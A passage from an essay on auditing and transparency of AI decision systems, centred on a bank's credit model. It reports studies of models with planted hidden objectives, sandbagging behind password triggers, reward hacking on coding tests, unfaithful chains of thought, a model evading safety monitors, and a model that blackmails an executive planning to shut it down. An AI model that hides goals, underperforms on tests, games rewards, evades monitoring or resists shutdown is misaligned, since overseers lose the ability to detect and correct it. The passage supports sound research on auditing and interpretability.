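A bank that runs its own credit model has less excuse for leaving a changed model unaudited, since it decides when to change the model and can order an audit each time.

### Proving which model ran

A version label is only as good as the word of whoever supplies it. Remote attestation offers stronger evidence. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes a design for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. It works roughly as follows:

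1. The model runs in a sealed area of a processor, which protects it from whoever operates the machine.
2. When the area starts up, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software, the model's weights, the scoring criteria and the prompt template. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. An outside verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a published list of approved versions.
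4. For each application, the system signs a record of the original file, the text the model received, the output and the time. Any later change to the output breaks the signature.

This design doesn't require anyone outside the bank to see the weights. If the bank adopted it, an auditor could test a model identified by its fingerprint, and each later refusal could come with evidence that the same model produced it. The bank could no longer switch models secretly, so the 180-point range would lose most of its importance. The auditor's estimate of 20 points, give or take 13, would hold as long as the fingerprint stayed the same and the applicants remained similar.

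Attestation can't show that the model is good. As Bicakci points out, a biased model or flawed criteria would pass every check if the agency applied them consistently. The evidence also depends on the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware. An agency that keeps its own list of approved versions has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. The signed records cover only the runs that someone presents, so a bank could score an application under two approved versions and show the result it preferred, unless it had to account for every run.

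Bicakci's paper is a proposal and reports no measurements of speed or cost. Zero-knowledge proofs would not require trusting a chip manufacturer, but Bicakci considers them far too slow for large language models at present.

A fingerprint identifies the model but not the people who chose it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological record that covers both. It would link technical events, such as training runs and updates, to decisions such as approvals and waivers, and its format would make later alterations detectable. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer, and the bank's underwriters later tell him it was unsuitable. To find the cause, the bank needs to know which version was live, what instructions and settings it had, who approved it, and whether anyone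 had made an emergency change. At many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files and emails.

A record like this can prove that nobody has rewritten an entry, but not that the entry was true, and it omits events that nobody logged. A bank that rents its model may also know little more about it than the name it requested. A log of Facchini's calls to GPT-4.1 would show the same name in September 2025 and September 2026, even though the pattern of answers had changed. Ojewale and colleagues want records that connect across organisations, so that the bank's entry could link to the provider's. The provider would have to agree to that, and the contracts Facchini read don't even require it to announce a change to the model.

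## Whether auditors can find hidden flaws in language models

An auditor who wants to measure the bank's approval gap knows what to calculate, but with a language model she may not know what kind of flaw to look for. A reliable record of which version ran won't help her work that out. If she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the model is sound or she missed something.

Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games. One group plants a flaw in a model, a second group investigates without knowing what it is, and the first group then reveals the answer. Because the first group knows what it planted, it can count the auditors' misses and, if some of the models are sound, their false alarms. These games therefore provide the most direct evidence on whether an attached layer detects what it is supposed to.

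In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which four teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second program that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. They trained it to cater to those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Some teams could only query the model, while others could also look inside it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

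The result is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample. The game also included no sound models, so we can't tell from it how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

### Fifty-six flawed models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One copy flattered every user, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

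The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many fragments of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
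| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that steers the model's internal calculations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool did the most harm. It often made models report faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. Other tools failed because the agent hardly used them. The agent never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also missed good evidence. When one tool picked up signs of programming-competition problems inside a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

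Tools that read the model's internals gave mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

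These results complicate Casper, Charnock and their colleagues' argument for deeper access. Access to a model's internals helps only an auditor who can interpret them, and the best tools here needed only control over the model's input and output text. In some cases, internal access made a large difference. Using ordinary chat, the agent found one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable concepts, it did so in eight. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

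The test behind these success rates also favored the auditor. Every model had a planted flaw, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A regulator could hardly accuse a company of ten faults just because one of them was probably real.

### Mixing in sound models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a game that did penalise false alarms. The institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides abilities during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A model that conceals its skill at hacking, for example, might reach the public with too few safeguards.

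A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a kind of password, and the other three were sound. The red team also gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-answer, to mislead the auditors.

The auditors, known as the blue team, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use simple classifiers called probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. The table gives their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

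| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it reported that Cedar was the only model fit to release.

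Reading transcripts and varying the prompts failed on Cedar because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The probes did better and correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The most effective technique was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try it on every model and task. Later analysis suggested that it would probably have shown that Oak was sandbagging and Yew was not.

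Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. An auditor could retrain a copy to find out what a model can really do, which Charnock and colleagues' second access level would allow. But only the developer can deploy the retrained model, so a detachable layer cannot provide this remedy.

One blue team and five models are too small a sample to estimate an error rate, and someone tossing a coin would also have got two or three models right on average. The game does show that specialists with 240 hours and a copy of the weights can be wrong about most of the models they examine, at least when an opponent is trying to fool them.

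### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations. A flaw that develops gradually from ordinary training may be spread more widely and leave no such trace.

They may also be harder to find. The red team trained underperformance directly into its models, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. If a model arrived at sandbagging through its own reasoning, its chain of thought might reveal it, but the model might also resist the retraining that worked well on Cedar and Oak.

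Nobody knows which way of planting a flaw best imitates the faults of future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing each tool on flaws planted in many ways. The problem is much smaller for credit models, because a planted penalty for certain postcodes is much the same kind of rule that a real lender's model might contain. For language models, an auditor's failure to find the planted flaw in a game is a good reason to doubt its clean report, but success is weaker evidence that the report is right, because the real fault may be of a different kind.

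### What the written reasoning leaves out

Auditors can read a language model's chain of thought as well as its answer. The chain of thought can affect the answer, but it is not guaranteed to mention what determined the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having models answer a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours a particular option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint presumably made the difference, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned its influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it did in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed account isn't necessarily more honest. When training rewarded models for exploiting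 hints, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available models. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The low rates for the first two models are therefore not inherent to chains of thought.

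The rates also depend on the grading method. Three automated methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, although final answers may simply leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the answer learns much less about what influenced it.

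Models can also be inconsistent without any hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes when asked the reverse. Models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely so.

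For a borrower who wants the actual reason for her refusal, even the best of these rates is too low.

### Monitoring an incomplete account

A monitor that looks for misbehaviour needs the chain of thought to reveal bad intentions often enough to be useful, even if the text leaves out much of what the model computed. Researchers call this property monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons to expect it.

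A language model's reasoning can appear in the text it writes for two reasons. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves upwards through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A later layer can send its results back to an earlier one only through text that the model writes and then reads, so a long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through that text. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

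A model can pick up a hint and choose option B without writing anything down, so the hint experiments largely measure its propensity to write out its reasoning. Low scores on them don't show that a model could plan a complicated cyberattack without leaving a trace. But even when a model has to reason in writing to complete a task, only some of that reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text. The incriminating part might be missing, or people might be unable to understand it. Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of safety for this reason, and add that some dangerous actions may not require much reasoning.

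Korbak and colleagues also describe the monitorability of chains of thought as fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could cause the reasoning to drift away from ordinary English. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make it less accurate. Publishing chains of thought would let users spot and report problems, but a company worried about its reputation might then train the model to write reassuring ones. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against publication. The risk complicates accountability, because outside scrutiny could give the company a motive to make the evidence less reliable.

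They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using another language model to grade two aspects of monitorability: legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

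### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in sabotage tests. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its chain of thought rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

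OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions in its alignment tests. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the argument from necessity.

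GPT-6 Astra's monitorability also declined on OpenAI's standard tests, according to a passage from the system card (OpenAI's detailed safety report) quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the same report as calling the decrease "substantial". Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider the alignment results alongside the limits of its monitoring and the model's awareness of being tested.

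Astra's design may also matter. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more reasoning before the model writes anything. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs could weaken the argument from necessity. The experts in Fortune's report feared that other companies would take looping further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning, though they didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

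OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. The obvious place to look is inside the model.

### Reading a model's internal representations

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published one such technique, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. The lens turns a model's internal state into a list of words. It is a detachable layer because the researchers build it after the model is trained, and reading with it does not change the model.

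At each position in a text, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activation h at one layer would affect the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 varied texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Apart from some rescaling, the lens multiplies an activation by J and then by the matrix the model uses to choose words, which gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange".

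A word list could look plausible by coincidence, so the researchers also tested it by changing the activation. They asked the model to think of a sport, found "Soccer" in the word list, and replaced that component of the activation with the one for "Rugby". The model then named rugby. This is much like changing the postcode on a loan application and running the model again, except that the researchers made the change inside the model.

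Over many such trials, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split the model's ordinary representation of each concept into a part the lens could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which made up about 93% of the representation, worked in only 5%. The lens therefore seems to identify the part that determines the model's answers.

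In a safety test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The lens had already shown words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers deleted the components for words of this kind, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. An auditor who had watched only its normal behaviour would have given it a perfect score. If deleting an equal number of unrelated components had no such effect, we could be more confident that recognising the test made the difference.

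The researchers then tried the lens on two models with planted flaws. The first was the model from the 2025 auditing game. Even on an ordinary question like "What is 17 times 23?", the lens's top 25 words included "reward" or "bias". Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the planted objective. The second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens produced many words such as "fake" and "secretly" for this model and almost none for a clean version.

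These comparisons are a good start, but the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor in a blind game would have to notice "bias" in a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and then work out what it meant. The agent in AuditBench failed at this kind of task. The auditor would also usually have no clean version of the model for comparison.

Both models had learned about their flaws from invented documents, the method that made AuditBench's models easiest to audit. In the coding model, the suspicious words appeared after it had trained on the documents but before it learned to cheat. The lens may therefore have partly detected what the model had read rather than what it was disposed to do. Still, the signal grew stronger as the model learned to cheat and weaker after safety training, so it seems to partly reflect the model's behaviour.

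A better test would give the lens to auditors who don't know the flaw, and include sound models with odd habits, as the UK game did. The lens's readings should also disappear in an untrained model, a check that several older explanation methods failed. So far there is little independent confirmation, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reports reproducing a small example on an open model. Outside auditors would need deep access to Claude to repeat the main experiments on it.

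The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" apparently referred to the situation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the same word appeared when the model, having failed to find a software bug, decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. An auditor would need the transcript to tell these apart. Gurnee and colleagues caution that misbehaviour the model has practised enough might become automatic and bypass the representations the lens can read, and an auditor would then see nothing unusual.

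## What built-in transparency provides and where it falls short

A bank can make lending decisions with a model that people can read instead of relying on tools to interpret an opaque one. Such models, which statisticians have built for decades, take three main forms.

### Rules, points and curves

Rudin's four-line rule list for predicting rearrest is one form of built-in transparency. A reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, which comes with a questionnaire of more than 100 items. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

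A scoring table assigns points instead. Rudin prints this one, also for rearrest:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| At least five prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total s gives a predicted risk of 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s)). A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73%. Berk Ustun and Rudin designed the method that finds such tables. It searches through small whole numbers of points for the table that minimises

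average of log(1 + e^(−y·t)) + C × (number of facts used)

where y is +1 for people the police rearrested and −1 for everyone else, t is a person's total including a constant, and C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter table.

An additive model uses curves instead of points. A lending model might have one curve for income and one for debt, and add the applicant's values on the two curves. Unlike in the SHAP example, the order of the inputs doesn't change the terms.

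The bank still has some choice about which reason to put in a refusal letter. The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way of picking the main reasons from a points system. For example, the lender may compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose she gets 12 points for income and 7 for debt. People who just passed average 20 and 12, so income is her weakest point by that comparison. All applicants average 15 and 14, which makes debt her weakest point instead. Anyone with the table can check either statement, which is a considerable improvement on two conflicting SHAP printouts.

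### The asthma term

The best-known case for readable models comes from the research behind Zerilli's pneumonia example. In the 1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records revealed the misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death. The researchers decided against using the network on patients because, although they could have corrected it for asthma, they had no way of knowing what else it had learned.

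Rich Caruana, who had worked on that project, returned to the data with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted an additive model, with extra terms for some pairs of inputs, to records of about 14,000 patients. The asthma pattern appeared as a visible term. So did similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which no one had noticed from the old rules. A doctor could delete such a term or redraw it by hand.

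The asthma case is strong evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern before anyone is hurt, but recognising the pattern depended on people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish transparency about a model's mechanism from transparency about causes that a scientist in the field would recognise, and the asthma term provided only the first. The records don't show how asthmatics would fare with less care, so a doctor who redraws the term has to estimate the risk. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the model might learn the same pattern from related details such as wheezing, where nobody thinks to look.

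### Whether readable models are less accurate

In the pneumonia study, the readable model was also slightly more accurate than a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the readable model ranked the one who died as higher risk 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the random forest.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off between accuracy and readability more broadly, comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used alternatives. It found no strict trade-off in 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as loan records).

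That supports Rudin's claim that readable models are usually about as accurate, but it doesn't mean they always are. In TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, a modern additive model placed behind the leading boosted trees and neural networks. Opaque methods also keep improving. TabPFN, a neural network that Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is trained on millions of artificial tables before it is applied to real ones, and it outperformed well-tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The differences are often small, but a bank that decides a million applications a year would make 5,000 more errors with a model half a percentage point less accurate. It would be reasonable to require the bank to measure the difference in accuracy on its own data before it claims to need an opaque model.

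There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models in some fields. Statisticians use the name Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for all the models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

{ f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

If the best model misjudges 2,000 of 10,000 borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misjudges at most 2,100. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr argued in 2022 that when this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Later work by Semenova and colleagues suggests that noisy outcomes tend to produce large sets. Whether someone repays a loan depends on illness, redundancy and luck, which no application form records, so a complicated model has little more to learn than a simple one. The argument is much weaker for a photograph of a tumour, because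 the image may contain the answer but no short formula over its pixels can extract it.

A large Rashomon set also gives the bank more freedom. Among equally accurate rule lists, one may use postcode and another not, and their approval gaps may differ. The bank then can't say it had to accept the 20-point gap to keep its accuracy. But it can pick whichever list suits it, and readers who see only the published list won't know what the alternatives were.

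### Concepts between the input and the answer

For images, researchers have tried making just one stage of a neural network readable. In a concept bottleneck model, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, the network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray. A simple second stage then predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur estimate can change it and see the new prediction.

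On the knee X-rays, these models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of images. The bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% when Koh and colleagues trained both stages together, and about 24% when they trained the stages separately.

Part of the advantage of joint training may come from leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't describe. A lender's model might report "stable employment: 0.72" for one applicant and "0.74" for another. If the second stage can use such small differences, the model may learn to encode postcode in them. The applicant would then see employment given as the reason, even though postcode also affected the decision. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 using handwritten digits. They gave a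 model only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and tested it on images containing neither. It still distinguished odd digits from even ones well above chance.

Developers can reduce leakage by allowing only a yes or no value for each concept, or by training the stages separately, but both usually make the model less accurate. Even without leakage, nobody can see how the first stage decided that a knee has bone spurs.

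### Language models with most connections removed

Nobody can write a language model as a rule list, but small ones can be made much easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections for a person to follow.

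They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. A later component finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. Another circuit determines how many brackets close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average. When they tried one, the model closed the nested list with too few brackets. Long lists caused the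 same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the circuit led them to a fault they had not seen in the model's behaviour, which is what an auditor would hope for.

Each of the three circuits interpreted by hand took a researcher roughly a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that single weights are also easier to explain in weight-sparse models, where a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained, far more than in ordinary models.

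A sparse model may be easier to interpret, but finding a circuit in it still requires a separate procedure after training, and the resulting explanation may still need checking. Researchers fix the parts outside the circuit at their averages, which creates an altered model that might do the task in a different way. Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit's parts from the full model badly damaged its performance, but they acknowledge that their method is not a perfect test of faithfulness. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced their main results and presented evidence that the circuits may not match the model's true computations.

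Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading systems, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls the scale needed to match ordinary models "currently impractical". Gao's team doesn't seem to regard the method as a replacement for ordinary models. A forum post on the work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a readable model from scratch as a downside that the researchers accept because it gives clean circuits. The team has also begun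 to link sparse models to ordinary ones in order to study the latter indirectly.

### Language models with named concepts

The start-up Guide Labs has applied the concept bottleneck to a much larger language model. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a model with 8 billion parameters that routes its output through about 33,000 named concepts and roughly 100,000 more that the model discovered itself. The longer technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains the method.

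An ordinary transformer does most of the work. Just before the model chooses its words, a concept layer splits the transformer's internal state into three parts, and each possible word gets a score that is exactly the sum of their contributions:

score = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the two largest contributions to one passage of the answer came from the concepts "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each word, and the concept layer supplies about 88% of the total contribution, counting positive and negative amounts alike. That percentage combines named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the named concepts contribute on their own.

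The layer passes the removal test for built-in transparency, because the model's words depend on it. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises the concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. That is unlikely in the simplest sense, because each concept's contribution is added directly into a word's score. Leakage seems the more serious concern. In an example from Guide Labs, a concept labelled "sports" might also encode gender. Late in the main training run, the named and discovered concepts began to carry overlapping information. Further training reduced the company's measure of this overlap by 19%, so some of it remained.

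Guide Labs also tested whether the names make sense to people. Eight annotators looked at lists of words typical of 34 concepts and rated possible names from 1 to 5. The company's machine-written names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. But in an earlier stage, with 100 concepts, annotators found a recognisable idea in the word list only 55% of the time. These ratings concern words in the training data, so they can't show what a concept's value encodes inside the model.

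The concept layer also doesn't show why the transformer activated "Risk and Danger". Guide Labs says it doesn't claim people can understand the entire model. The software lists training texts selected for their similarity to an answer, but it doesn't show that they caused the answer.

| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights | 8 billion parameters |
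| What people can trace | The steps behind a few simple coding tasks | How much each concept adds to each word's score |
| What stays hard to read | Complicated behaviour, which would need very large circuits | How the model arrives at the concepts |
| Cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Benchmark average about 10% below similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times the computing power |

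The last figure mixes the effect of the concept layer with the effect of a smaller training budget. To separate them, Guide Labs trained families of models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small penalty that didn't grow as computing power increased. This result is hopeful because it suggests that a much larger model could have such a layer too. But it comes from the developer, and nobody has tested the prediction at the scale of the leading models.

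Readable models are currently far less capable than the best opaque ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Steerling-8B scores 46.4%. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and the best models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4. Steerling-8B also solved only 8.5% of the problems on a standard programming test. A company that needs a capable coding assistant can't yet replace an opaque model with either kind of readable one.

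### What people do with a model they can read

Even a very simple model can make its users worse at catching its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that used two or eight details of each apartment, and they saw either its formula or only its predictions. Every version of the model made the same predictions. A comparison group had no model.

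Participants who saw a formula that used two details about each apartment were the best at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than others did. Some apartments were unusual, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula corrected such errors less than people who couldn't.

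This is probably because the formula gave them too much to take in. In a later experiment, the researchers pointed out the unusual details to some participants, and the disadvantage largely disappeared. The participants were online workers, not loan officers or doctors, so the size of the effect in a bank is unknown. Still, the warning that helped was a detachable layer added to a transparent model.

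This is consistent with the pneumonia study, because Caruana and colleagues studied the model's terms at length before any hospital relied on them, whereas the participants judged one apartment after another with the formula in front of them. A bank could reasonably have specialists examine every term in advance, then give its loan officers a prediction and a warning about unusual applications.

A transparent model can also be too long to follow. Each "otherwise" in a rule list means that none of the earlier lines applied, so someone refused by line 300 has to check the previous 299 to confirm that the refusal is correct. She would also struggle to say how the whole list treats people like her. Caruana and colleagues' second model, for hospital readmission, used nearly 4,000 inputs. A doctor could look up the largest terms for one patient but could hardly read the whole model. Such a model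 is transparent in principle, but most readers would still need a summary, which might mislead them.

A bank can also keep a readable model secret, and may have more reason to than with a complex one, because a competitor could quickly copy a five-line scoring table. Applicants don't benefit from the model's simplicity unless the law or a contract requires the bank to publish it. An auditor benefits more, because a simple model takes far fewer queries to test, but only if she can confirm that the bank actually uses it. Publishing the model still doesn't give applicants or auditors the power to make the bank respond to them.

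### Proposals to build transparency in

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, want researchers to design readable networks instead of explaining opaque ones, partly because, they argue, post-hoc tools give conflicting explanations. They argue that people need explanations that are real-time, accurate, actionable, understandable and consistent. Their two suggested approaches are adaptive routing, in which a network uses only the parts relevant to each case, and tracking how a network changes over time.

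With adaptive routing, a borrower could learn that the network did not use her postcode, and this would describe how her decision was actually made. But the part that handles income might still be too complicated to understand. Tracking a network over time could help its developers, but if they can stop without changing any decision, the tracking is another detachable layer. Swamy and colleagues also define their five needs by what the reader receives, so a bank could meet all five and still refuse to reconsider the borrower's application.

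*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design that tries to include the institution, a "glassbox" for decisions such as who qualifies for unemployment benefit. A language model would read the applicant's documents, but a Bayesian network would make the inference. The network is a diagram of conditions, such as employment, income and residency, linked by explicit probabilities. Experts would draw it from the statute before anyone used it. A second language model would put the result into ordinary words.

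In Leonelli's example, the language model finds that an applicant is unemployed but detects weak signs of regular income. The Bayesian network flags the conflict and sends the model back to bank statements and contracts. The model finds no income on the second reading, and the network puts the probability of eligibility at 87%. The applicant could challenge a single condition, such as her contribution record, and the design includes a route for review and appeal.

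The language model's reading wouldn't count as fact. It would only shift a probability, by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose one in ten unemployed applicants has regular income, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the documents triple those odds to 3 to 9, the chance of regular income is 25%. A system that took the reading of the documents as fact would put that chance at 100%.

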